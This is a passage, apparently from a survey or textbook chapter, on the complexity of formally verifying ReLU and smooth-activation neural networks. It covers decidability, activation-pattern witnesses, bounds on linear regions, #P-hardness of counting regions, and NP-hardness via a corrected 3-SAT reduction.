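The sigmoid and tanh are curved on every interval, so no finite list of affine formulas can describe them, and the proof has no cases to enumerate. The lack of affine pieces does not by itself make the problem undecidable. A network whose units compute z² has no affine pieces either, but its output is a polynomial in its inputs, and Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison.

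For sigmoid and tanh networks, the earlier comparison with Tarski's exponential-function problem leaves the answer open. Bollig's proof of the equivalence shows why these functions are so much harder to handle than ReLUs. If η(r) stands for the logarithmic variant of the ReLU, which equals ln(1 + r) for positive r, then for every r between 0 and 1

σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + η(r) = ln r.

For r ≥ 1, η(r − 1) equals ln r. Formulas about such networks can therefore express the logarithm of any positive number and, by inverting it, the exponential. The rule x·y = e^(ln x + ln y) gives multiplication for positive numbers, and a few sign cases extend it to all numbers. Bollig's equivalence concerns formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" freely, a larger class than verification queries. A proof that the larger class is undecidable would not by itself settle whether verification queries are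 decidable.

Bournez and colleagues write that decidability for smooth activations depends on contested hypotheses, and they study a version of the problem with a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the violating region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable if the closest output falls between those distances. An accurate enough approximation of the network can then replace exact calculation. Their theorem for networks of width six implies that this version is decidable for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

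### Without rational weights, linear constraints or exact arithmetic

The proof still works with some irrational weights, such as √2. A computer can represent √2 exactly, as the positive solution of x² = 2, and can add, multiply and compare such numbers without error. But the proof fails if a weight can be any number whose digits a program can produce. For any program P, let r be 2⁻ᵏ if P halts after exactly k steps, and 0 if P never halts. Running P for n steps gives the first n binary digits of r. The network y = r·max(0, x), with the input constraint x = 1 and the output constraint y ≤ 0, gives a query that is sat exactly when r = 0, which means that P never halts. An algorithm that answered all such queries would therefore solve the halting problem, even though the network has only one ReLU and two patterns.

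Decidability does not require linear constraints, although linear programs do. Suppose the allowed inputs form a ball, so the squares of the pixel changes add up to at most some limit. Each pattern then gives a system of polynomial inequalities instead of a linear program, and by Tarski's theorem an algorithm can decide whether each system has a solution. The procedure still works, but it is no longer guaranteed to take polynomial time per pattern or to give a rational counterexample.

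The input region need not be bounded. This distinguishes the pattern argument from a common translation into mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange describe this translation in the journal version. For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output a, it introduces a variable s ≥ 0 and a switch b that is either 0 or 1, and requires

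z = a − s, a ≥ 0, a ≤ M⁺·(1 − b), s ≤ M⁻·b.

When b = 0, s must be 0 and the ReLU is active. When b = 1, a must be 0 and the ReLU is inactive. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough that z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. As Sälzer and Lange note, such constants are guaranteed to exist only if the query bounds every input. The cell inequalities contain no such constants. If we remove the limits on x1 and x2 from the query y ≤ −0.1, the procedure changes its answer to sat, which is correct because the network outputs −0.1 at (1.05, 0).

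The last premise is exact arithmetic. A solver that rounds may report that a linear program has no solution when it only just has one, so the proof requires calculations with exact fractions. If the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, the problem is different but still decidable. Four 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, so a width-four system that stored its state this way would repeat a state within 2¹²⁸ rounds. An algorithm could find every state the system would ever reach by running it until then.

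The undecidability theorem for repeated networks therefore requires unlimited precision. Bournez and colleagues explain that each simulated move along the machine's tape multiplies a number by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏ·ε after k rounds. An approximate simulation would eventually go wrong.

### Why the pattern is the natural witness

A decidable problem can still take an impractical amount of time to solve, so complexity theorists also classify problems by the resources they need. One important class is NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a witness, a text of polynomial length that lets an algorithm confirm the answer in polynomial time. The definition does not require a method for finding the witness, and proofs often use the word "guess" for this step. In verification, "yes" means sat.

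The obvious witness is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verification is in NP because one can check a counterexample by running it through the network and testing the constraints. This check is fast if the counterexample is short, but their proof did not limit how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange pointed out this gap in 2021 and noted that it remained in an extended version of the Reluplex paper.

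The gap matters because short systems of equations can have very long solutions. The equations x₁ = ½, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on make the k-th variable equal to 2 to the power −2ᵏ⁻¹, which takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ binary digits to write out. Thirty such equations produce a number with more than 500 million binary digits. A ReLU network cannot multiply its variables together like this, but a proof has to use that fact.

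Sälzer and Lange's proof uses the activation pattern as the witness instead. It has exactly n binary digits, so its length is not in doubt. To check it, we build a linear program with one variable for each input and each output, and two for each ReLU: its pre-activation z and its output a. The program contains the query's constraints and the equations that express each weighted sum. For each ReLU, it also contains

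- z ≥ 0 and a = z, if the digit is 1;
- z ≤ 0 and a = 0, if the digit is 0.

This is the same linear program as before, except that it keeps the neurons' values as variables instead of substituting them away. Its coefficients are the network's weights, so its size grows in proportion to the network and the query, and an algorithm can decide it in polynomial time. If it has a solution, every ReLU equation holds, and the inputs in that solution form a counterexample. Conversely, running any counterexample through the network gives values for all the variables, and the signs of the pre-activations give a pattern whose program those values solve. So a query is sat exactly when some pattern passes the check, which proves that verification is in NP.

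The missing limit on the counterexample's length follows from the linear programming result above. The linear program for a successful pattern has a solution of polynomial size, and the inputs in that solution form a short counterexample. Sälzer and Lange state this as a corollary in the journal version. Katz and colleagues were therefore right that a counterexample can serve as the witness, but the proof that it is short enough relies on the activation pattern.

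Bournez and colleagues prove the same limit for repeated networks by starting from an arbitrary real counterexample. They record the phase of every ReLU in every round and write down the linear inequalities for that pattern. The original counterexample satisfies these inequalities, so they also have a short rational solution, even if the counterexample is irrational.

This result also makes it possible to decide queries by listing all rational inputs and testing each one. Every sat query has a rational counterexample, so the search always stops on sat queries. The length of the shortest counterexample also has a computable upper bound, so the search can answer unsat once it has tried every rational input up to that length without finding a counterexample. The proof that this algorithm works depends on activation patterns, although the algorithm itself does not use them.

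We call the pattern the natural witness mainly because it isolates the hard part of the problem. Once we know the pattern, we can find the inputs with a linear program, however many inputs there are. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the need for guessing comes from the ReLUs and not from the real-valued inputs. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit. A network with 784 inputs and ten ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs per query. Neurons without an activation function add no cases, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

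The length of the pattern also helps explain how the difficulty grows when a network runs repeatedly. For T rounds, the pattern has nT digits. If T is written in unary, as a row of T strokes, this length is polynomial in the length of the query, and Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If T is written in binary, twenty digits can specify about a million rounds, so the pattern can be exponentially longer than the query. The problem is then complete for NEXP, the corresponding class that allows witnesses of exponential length and checks that take exponential time. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable.

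### Decidability without patterns

Patterns are not the only way to prove that ReLU verification is decidable. Bollig translates the whole network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic whose statements combine linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The equation a = max(0, z) becomes

(z ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (z > 0 and a = z).

The translation takes polynomial time, and an algorithm can decide every statement of this logic.

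Bollig proves the second fact with Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences of symbols. A real number becomes an infinite sequence of binary digits with a sign and a point. One automaton reads three numbers side by side and tracks the carried digit to check that the third is the sum of the other two. Another checks whether one number is at most another. These combine into automata for larger formulas. Joining two automata handles "or", taking the complement handles "not", and deleting one of the sequences handles "there exists". The formula is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some sequence, which an algorithm can test. The construction never lists activation patterns.

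The automaton construction can decide a wider range of questions. For example, a network is surjective if for every output there exists an input that produces it. Checking one linear program per pattern does not decide surjectivity, because the definition combines "for all" with "there exists" and so is not a search for one violating input. The automaton construction decides it without any change.

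Covering the wider range can take more computation. Bollig warns that alternating "not" with "there exists" may enlarge the automaton exponentially, and reports a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of the smallest automata of a certain kind for formulas in this logic. For an ordinary query, the pattern procedure solves only 2ⁿ linear programs, each in polynomial time.

Bollig also states that deciding formulas that use only "there exists" is NP-complete. Ordinary verification queries have this form. A natural witness for such a formula records which side of each "or" is true, which leaves only a system of linear inequalities to check. In the formula for a ReLU network, the two sides of each "or" are the inactive and active phases, so choosing a side for every ReLU means choosing an activation pattern. Activation patterns therefore reappear when we want an efficient way to check the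 answer.

Decidability alone therefore does not depend on activation patterns. Patterns show more precisely where the difficulty lies, because they separate the 2ⁿ choices of phase from the linear programs that remain. The automaton construction gives every input and neuron variable its own sequence of digits, so it does not show that a query with many inputs and few ReLUs is easy.

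## How many activation patterns a network can have

The procedure in the previous section solves a linear program for every string of n digits, including strings whose cells are empty. Skipping empty cells and cells that contain no input the query allows would save work. The running example has 16 strings and seven non-empty cells, all of which meet the square −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1. The number of cells that meet the input set depends on the query. If both inputs had to lie between −0.4 and 0.4, a1 + a2 would never exceed 0.8, so z3 would always be negative and only the four cells 1101, 1001, 0101 and 0001 would remain.

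The counts below include only cells with volume and treat cells that coincide as one. Without this convention, a network whose biases are all zero would always have 2ⁿ cells, because every pre-activation is zero at the origin and the origin therefore lies in every closed cell. Many of these cells may be thin, meaning that they have no volume. A verifier can ignore thin cells because the cells with volume cover every input. Finitely many thin cells cannot fill even a small ball, so every input is a limit of inputs from cells with volume. There are only finitely many cells with volume, and each includes its boundary, so one of them contains the input itself.

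### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the border of each neuron is a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The cells are the pieces into which m hyperplanes cut the input space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, count them with a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. The number of pieces is at most

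C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m.

The proof adds one hyperplane at a time. Let r(m, d) be the largest possible number of pieces. The first m − 1 hyperplanes make at most r(m − 1, d) pieces. The last hyperplane, H, cuts some of these in two, which adds one piece for each piece that H passes through. To count the additions, look at H itself. It has d − 1 dimensions, and the other hyperplanes cut it into at most r(m − 1, d − 1) parts, one for each piece that H passes through. So

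r(m, d) ≤ r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

The sums above satisfy the same recurrence with equality, because C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1). The count and the sum both equal 1 when m = 0 or d = 0, so the bound follows by induction. Hyperplanes in general position attain the bound. In the plane, general position means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly chosen hyperplanes are in general position with probability one, so a single layer usually has the largest possible count.

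A layer of 50 neurons on five inputs has at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

cells, although there are 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ strings. At least 99.9999997% of the strings therefore lead nowhere. The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs the bound is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, and with 50 or more it equals 2⁵⁰. A layer of 50 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image can realise every pattern.

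*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2020) shows that convolutional layers usually have fewer cells than Zaslavsky's bound allows. Each neuron depends on only part of the input, so the hyperplanes are usually not in general position. Suppose a layer has four inputs and applies five filters twice, first to inputs 1 and 2 and then to inputs 3 and 4. The five neurons for the first pair divide the plane of those two inputs into at most 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 pieces, and the other five do the same for the second pair. Together they make at most 16 × 16 = 256 cells, whereas ten hyperplanes in general position in four dimensions make 386.

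### How depth multiplies the cells

In a deeper network, a neuron's border bends only between cells of the earlier layers, so the neuron contributes at most one hyperplane to each of those cells. A layer of m neurons therefore cuts each existing cell into at most C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) pieces. For L layers of width m, multiplying these factors gives the upper bound

(C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d))ᴸ.

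Serra and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Montúfar with the version for layers of different widths. That version stops each layer's sum at the smaller of d and the smallest width so far, because a narrow layer limits how many dimensions its output can vary in.

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, so the bound for them is 2,369,936⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁸. This is a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings, but a verifier that solved a billion linear programs per second would still need more than 10²¹ years to check that many patterns.

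The product bound gives 4 × 4 = 16 for the running example, which is no better than counting strings. Serra and colleagues improve it by accounting for inactive neurons. If only k neurons of a layer are active on some cell, the layer's output varies in at most k dimensions there, which limits how finely the next layer can cut the cell. In the example, the second layer can cut the cell where both first-layer neurons are active into at most four pieces, and each of the two cells with one active neuron into at most three. Where neither is active, the second layer receives only zeros and cannot cut the cell. The improved bound is therefore 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. The actual count is seven because z4 is always positive and so has no border.

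This refinement shows that depth can also reduce the number of cells. A network with two layers of two ReLUs has at most 11 cells, however many inputs it has, whereas a single layer of four ReLUs on four inputs can have all 16. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, one layer can have more cells than several layers of equal width with the same total number of ReLUs. But with only five inputs and layers of width 50, their bound is the same as the product bound.

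### A network that folds its input

An upper bound does not tell us whether any network comes close to it. Montúfar and colleagues construct networks whose number of regions does grow exponentially with depth. The idea is easiest to see with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons per layer. The first layer computes

t = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

As x goes from 0 to ½, t rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. The subtraction is a weighted sum, so the next layer can include it in its own weights.

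The second layer applies the same formula to t instead of x. Its second neuron switches at t = ½, which occurs at both x = ¼ and x = ¾, so a single neuron produces two borders. The corresponding neuron in the third layer produces four, at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞. After L layers, the interval is divided into 2ᴸ cells of equal length, although the network has only 2L ReLUs. For example, in a three-layer network, the first layer sends x = 0.3 to 0.6, and the second sends 0.6 to 0.8. The second neuron of a layer is active when the layer's input is at least ½, so the pattern of x = 0.3 is 10 in the first layer and 11 in the other two.

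A layer of p neurons can fold the interval p times. With s = p·x, it computes

t = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − …,

with p terms in all, so that t runs back and forth between 0 and 1. The last layer does not need to fold anything. It can place p borders inside the interval and cut it into p + 1 pieces, which gives pᴸ⁻¹·(p + 1) cells in total. For six layers of 50 neurons, that is 15,937,500,000. A single layer of 300 neurons on one input has at most 301 cells, because 300 points cut a line into 301 parts. Serra and colleagues later found the exact maximum for one input, which for six layers of 50 is 51⁶ = 17,596,287,801.

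For more inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide the neurons of each layer into d groups, and each group folds one coordinate. If d divides m, this gives at least

(m/d)^(d(L−1)) · (C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d))

linear regions. A network has at least as many cells as linear regions, so the same lower bound holds for cells. The table compares two ways of arranging 300 ReLUs.

| Arrangement | Largest number of cells, one input | Largest number of cells, five inputs |
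|---|---|---|
| One layer of 300 | 301 | 19,918,128,986 |
| Six layers of 50 | 17,596,287,801 | Between 2.4 × 10³¹ and 1.8 × 10³⁸ |

Montúfar and colleagues point out that each region in the construction has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights removes none of them. The probability of getting at least this many regions with weights picked at random from a suitable range is therefore greater than zero, though it may be extremely small.

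### Random and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of cells in 2019. Their theorem covers networks with random weights and biases under two main conditions: the pre-activations must not change too steeply with the input, and the biases must not concentrate too tightly around particular values. For every sufficiently large cube of inputs, the expected number of cells that meet the cube, divided by its volume, is then at most

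(T·n)ᵈ / d!

if n is at least d. The constant T depends on how steep the pre-activations and how concentrated the biases may be. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

In the simplest case, a network with one input, a cell can end only where some pre-activation crosses zero. A neuron can produce many borders only if its pre-activation rises and falls many times and its bias places zero within the range of those swings. With moderate slopes and widely spread biases, we expect only a few crossings per neuron in each unit of length. A folding network avoids this limit because its slopes double with every layer and its biases have exactly the right values.

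Hanin and Rolnick also argued, less formally, that the average number of patterns over the whole input space should be about nᵈ/d! for both shallow and deep networks. For 300 neurons and five inputs, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰, whereas the folding construction gives at least 2.4 × 10³¹.

They tested whether training changes this by training networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counting the cells on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The counts began near n²/2, dipped slightly and recovered. They then trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which more cells should help. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons, the predicted count is 96²/2 = 4,608, while the product bound allows 148,035,889. The number of cells rose during training but stayed within a small multiple of its initial value.

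Vincent and Schwager report counts of a similar order. One of their random networks, with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, has 1,048,576 possible activation strings but only 166 cells. The estimate n²/2 gives 200. They write that a given input set can contain between 10⁵ and 10⁶ cells for networks with a few hundred neurons.

Later work has found that the count does change during training, at least locally. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, at the same time as the networks became harder to fool with small changes to their inputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that trained networks still typically have fewer regions than the theoretical bounds allow, that training options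 affect the number and size of the regions, and that many neighbouring regions have similar affine formulas.

A verifier cannot rely on any of these averages. Hanin and Rolnick note that their two conditions are not guaranteed to keep holding during training. Even if the average is correct, an individual network can have far more cells. For image networks the average helps little anyway, because d appears in the exponent.

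### Counting the cells of a given network

Knowing how many cells a network has would help in deciding whether to enumerate them. Stargalla and colleagues proved in 2025 that computing the exact number is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. The result holds for all six definitions of a linear region. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the witnesses for an instance of an NP problem, and most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves its hardest problems.

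The proof builds on work by Linial on hyperplanes, which connects cells to graphs. Given a graph, the network has one input for each vertex and one neuron max(0, xᵤ − xᵥ) for each edge, where u and v are the ends of the edge. An activation pattern then gives every edge a direction, from the larger value to the smaller. The cell has nonzero volume exactly when these directions form no cycle, because a cycle would require some number to be larger than itself.

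For a triangle, the neurons are max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x3) and max(0, x1 − x3). Six of the eight patterns correspond to the six possible orders of three numbers. The pattern 110 would require x1 > x2 > x3 > x1, and 001 would require the reverse, so their closed cells contain only the line x1 = x2 = x3. Counting the cells is therefore the same as counting the ways to direct a graph's edges without creating a cycle, which is #P-complete.

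Stargalla and colleagues show that, under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions of a network with two or more hidden layers, even within an exponential factor. If we define regions by the function alone, deciding whether such a network has more than one is already NP-hard. For one hidden layer, their test for cancelling slopes decides this in polynomial time, but a good algorithm for approximating the number of regions would settle old open questions about hyperplanes.

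### Listing the cells when the number of inputs is fixed

The graph construction needs a new input for every vertex, so its difficulty comes from networks with many inputs. If the input dimension d and depth L are fixed and only the width m grows, the product bound is at most a constant times mᵈᴸ, which is polynomial in m.

A short list of cells helps only if we can find it without going through all 2ⁿ strings. One way is to start with the whole input space as a single cell and add the neurons one at a time, beginning with the first layer. On each cell found so far, the next neuron's pre-activation is an affine function, and two linear programs find its largest and smallest values. If these have opposite signs, the neuron's border splits the cell in two. Otherwise the neuron stays in one phase throughout the cell, and we only add a digit to the cell's pattern. Hanin and Rolnick counted cells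 this way on their two-dimensional slices, but checked the signs at each cell's corners instead of solving linear programs.

The list never gets shorter, so if it ends with N cells, we have solved at most 2nN linear programs. The query needs one more for each cell. With d and L fixed, N is polynomial in the width, so verification takes polynomial time. The exponent dL can still be large, though, and is 30 for five inputs and six layers. The next section discusses why an exponent that grows with d is hard to avoid.

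Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved such a result for networks with one hidden layer. They use an algorithm by Avis and Fukuda to list the regions formed by m hyperplanes. For fixed d, the number of linear programs it solves grows like mᵈ⁺¹. On each region, the verifier solves one linear program per output constraint.

Ferlez and Shoukry also study two-level lattice networks, which have several layers but a special structure. Such a network has a list of N affine functions, takes the minimum over each of several subsets of the list, and outputs the largest of these minimums. Any two of the functions are equal on a hyperplane, so N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the order of all N values is fixed, and this order determines which function the network outputs. In tests with two inputs and up to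 N = 64 functions, which give 2,016 hyperplanes, the time to list the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number.

This doesn't make complicated functions easy to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a lattice network needs a separate entry in its list for every affine formula it uses. A deep network with exponentially many different formulas would therefore become exponentially large when rewritten as a lattice network, and the running time would be polynomial in that larger size.

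Vincent and Schwager's method also works on deep networks and can answer before the list is complete. It starts at some input, computes the pattern and cell there, and uses linear programs to remove redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality describes a face of the cell, with a neighbouring cell on the other side. The algorithm finds that neighbour's pattern by changing the digits of the neurons whose borders lie on the face. Several digits may have to change together, as in the earlier network y = max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x) + c, where both neurons switch at x = c and the pattern goes directly from 10 to 01. The algorithm repeats these steps until it finds no new cells. It finds every cell because a chain of neighbours connects any two.

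*Hyperlyve* (2026), a verifier for neural networks that certify the stability of control systems, also works through regions formed by hyperplanes, and its running time depends on how many there are.

Moving from cell to cell lets a verifier stop as soon as it finds a violation. For the query y ≥ 0.9 in the running example, suppose the verifier starts at (−0.5, 0), in cell 0001. The output there is always 0, so the linear program has no solution. Crossing the line x1 + x2 = 0 changes the first digit and leads to cell 1001, where y = x1 + x2. That cell contains the point (0, 0.95), where y = 0.95, so the verifier can return sat after two cells. For the query y ≤ −0.1, it has to visit all seven cells before it can return unsat.

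## Why the exponential worst case is believed unavoidable

A network can have exponentially many cells, and the procedures described so far may have to visit all of them. This does not prove that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, because some other algorithm might answer the query without going through the cells one by one.

### Many cells, one linear program

The graph network from the previous section has a neuron max(0, xᵤ − xᵥ) for each edge. If we add the reverse neuron max(0, xᵥ − xᵤ), each pair of neurons sums to |xᵤ − xᵥ|. The output y is the sum of all the neurons. If the graph has 20 vertices and an edge between every two of them, the network has 380 ReLUs and one cell for each possible order of the inputs, or 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ cells.

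A single linear program still settles any query of the form y ≤ t on this network. The same holds for every network whose weights after the first hidden layer are all nonnegative. Researchers call such a network input-convex because its output is a convex function of its input. The linear program keeps the neurons' outputs as variables, includes the input constraints and y ≤ t, and replaces each equation a = max(0, z) with the inequalities a ≥ z and a ≥ 0.

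Any counterexample gives a solution of this program, because the network's true values satisfy all the inequalities. Conversely, suppose the program has a solution with input x. The solution's first-layer values are at least as large as the network's true values at x. The weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so the same holds in every later layer and at the output. The network's true output at x is therefore at most t, so x is a counterexample.

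The opposite query, y ≥ t, is much harder on the same network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyzes this query when every input lies between 0 and 1. With all other inputs fixed, y is convex in the remaining one, so moving that input to at least one of 0 and 1 does not lower y. Repeating this for each input gives a point made only of zeros and ones. Such a point divides the vertices into two groups, and y counts the edges between them. The largest output is therefore the largest number of edges that any division can cut. Computing that number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Both queries involve the same cells, so the number of cells cannot explain the difference in difficulty.

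### Turning a formula into a network

To show that verification is hard, we show that a fast verifier could be used to quickly solve another problem that researchers believe is hard, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT instance is a formula whose variables can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

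3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, making P equal to NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are not equal. A reduction from 3-SAT to verification translates each formula, in polynomial time, into a query that is sat exactly when the formula can be made true. Katz and colleagues proposed such a reduction in 2017, and the version below includes a correction by Sälzer and Lange.

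The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and consists of four kinds of small building blocks, or gadgets.

| Gadget | Function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1 − x | Exchanges 0 and 1 |
| Clause | 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) | Gives 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1 |
| Conjunction | The sum of all clause outputs | Equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause gives 1 |
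| Zero-or-one | max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ | Gives 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1 |

The ReLU in the clause gadget prevents a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. Without it, a clause with extra true literals could make up for a false clause.

Consider the formula (X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or not X2 or X3). After we insert the negations, the conjunction gadget computes

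y = 2 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − 1).

The query requires y = 2 and an output of 0 from each of the three zero-or-one gadgets. Each equation is expressed as a pair of inequalities. The network has eight ReLUs, two for the clauses and six for the gadgets.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | First clause | Second clause | y | Each zero-or-one gadget | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
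| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½ | No |

The first row corresponds to the assignment in which only X1 is true, which satisfies the formula. Every satisfying assignment gives a counterexample. Conversely, the zero-or-one gadgets force any counterexample to consist of zeros and ones. Each clause gadget then outputs 0 or 1, so the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

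The activation pattern of the two ReLUs in a zero-or-one gadget shows which side of ½ the input is on, so choosing their phases amounts to choosing true or false for one variable.

### The fault in the original gadget

The last row of the table shows why the zero-or-one gadget is needed. Every clause outputs 1 when all inputs are ½, because its three literals add up to 1.5. Input constraints cannot exclude this point because they describe a convex set, and a convex set that contains both all zeros and all ones also contains their midpoint.

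Katz and colleagues meant to exclude such points with a different gadget,

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that an input between 0 and 1 could meet this condition only within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that the condition excludes nothing. At x = 2ε, for instance, the gadget outputs 0 if ε is small, which the condition allows. For any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes.

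The fault would make the reduction useless. For example, the formula containing all eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each way of negating them, is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. But the input (½, ½, ½) passes the original gadget and makes all eight clause gadgets output 1, so the query is sat. Every other formula also produces a sat query.

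Sälzer and Lange repair the proof with a small change. With ε = ½, the original gadget becomes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance from x to ½. They require this distance to be exactly ½, so x can only be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also published a repair in a later version of their paper. The theorem therefore still holds despite the error in the original proof. Verification is also in NP, as the activation-pattern witness shows, so it is NP-complete.

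### From "not polynomial" to exponential

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time verifier, but it still allows one whose running time grows like 2 to the power √n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption, closes most of this gap. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁾, where o(v) is any function that grows slower than linearly in v. By the sparsification lemma, ETH also rules out time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁺ᶜ⁾ for formulas with c clauses.

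The translation above uses two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause, so n = 2v + c. A verifier that ran in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ would therefore contradict the ETH. If the ETH holds, worst-case time must grow exponentially in n, as it does when checking all 2ⁿ patterns, although a smaller base, such as 1.1, remains possible.

### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

One might hope that the hard queries need complicated networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. They combine all the gadgets in a single sum,

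y = Σ (max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)) − Σ max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

where the first sum runs over the v variables and the second over the clauses. Each input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is then at most v/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative and is zero only if every clause is true. The single constraint y ≥ v/2 therefore checks everything at once. For the two-clause formula, the input (1, 0, 0) gives y = 1.5, which meets the bound, while (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

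The problem stays NP-hard even with sparse connections. Each ReLU can be limited to one input if the network may also contain neurons without an activation function. In that proof, the network outputs the sum of each clause's literals and the query requires each sum to be at least 1, so ReLUs are needed only to force the inputs to 0 or 1. If every neuron must be a ReLU, Sälzer and Lange prove hardness with two inputs per neuron. They also prove that the problem stays hard when weights and biases can take only three values: zero, any one positive rational and any one negative rational.

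The problem remains hard when the input region is small. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) take the graph network from the start of this section and multiply each |xᵤ − xᵥ| by a whole number that may be negative. They prove that deciding whether the output is positive anywhere is NP-complete. This network has no biases, so halving its input halves its output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to any other point. Verification with one hidden layer and one output is therefore hard for every fixed family of input regions that contain a ball, however small. Reducing the allowed change per pixel in a robustness query from 0.1 to 0.001 may make a particular network easier to verify, but it does not remove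 the worst case.

### Few inputs

All these constructions use one input per variable or vertex, so they leave open whether queries with few inputs are easy. Listing the cells takes roughly mᴸᵈ steps, and the exponent grows with the depth L and the input dimension d.

Parameterised complexity is the branch of complexity theory that studies such exponents. It expresses running time in terms of the instance length N and a second number k, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where f may grow very fast but the exponent c does not depend on k. For N = 1,000 and k = 10, a bound of this form such as 2ᵏ·N² is about a billion, while Nᵏ is 10³⁰.

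Some problems seem to require a running time whose exponent grows with the parameter. The standard example is Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices with an edge between every two of them. Trying all groups of k vertices takes about Nᵏ steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for Clique. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on follow W[1], each containing the one before. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in each of these classes are not fixed-parameter tractable.

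Having about mᵈ cells does not by itself force the running time to grow as mᵈ, as the problem of deciding injectivity shows. In 2024, Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer is injective in (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial factor. It searches for a cell on which the active neurons do not determine the input, considering at most d + 1 neurons at each step and going at most d steps deep. With five inputs, the search has at most 7,776 branches, whatever the width of the layer. They left open whether verification allows a similar shortcut.

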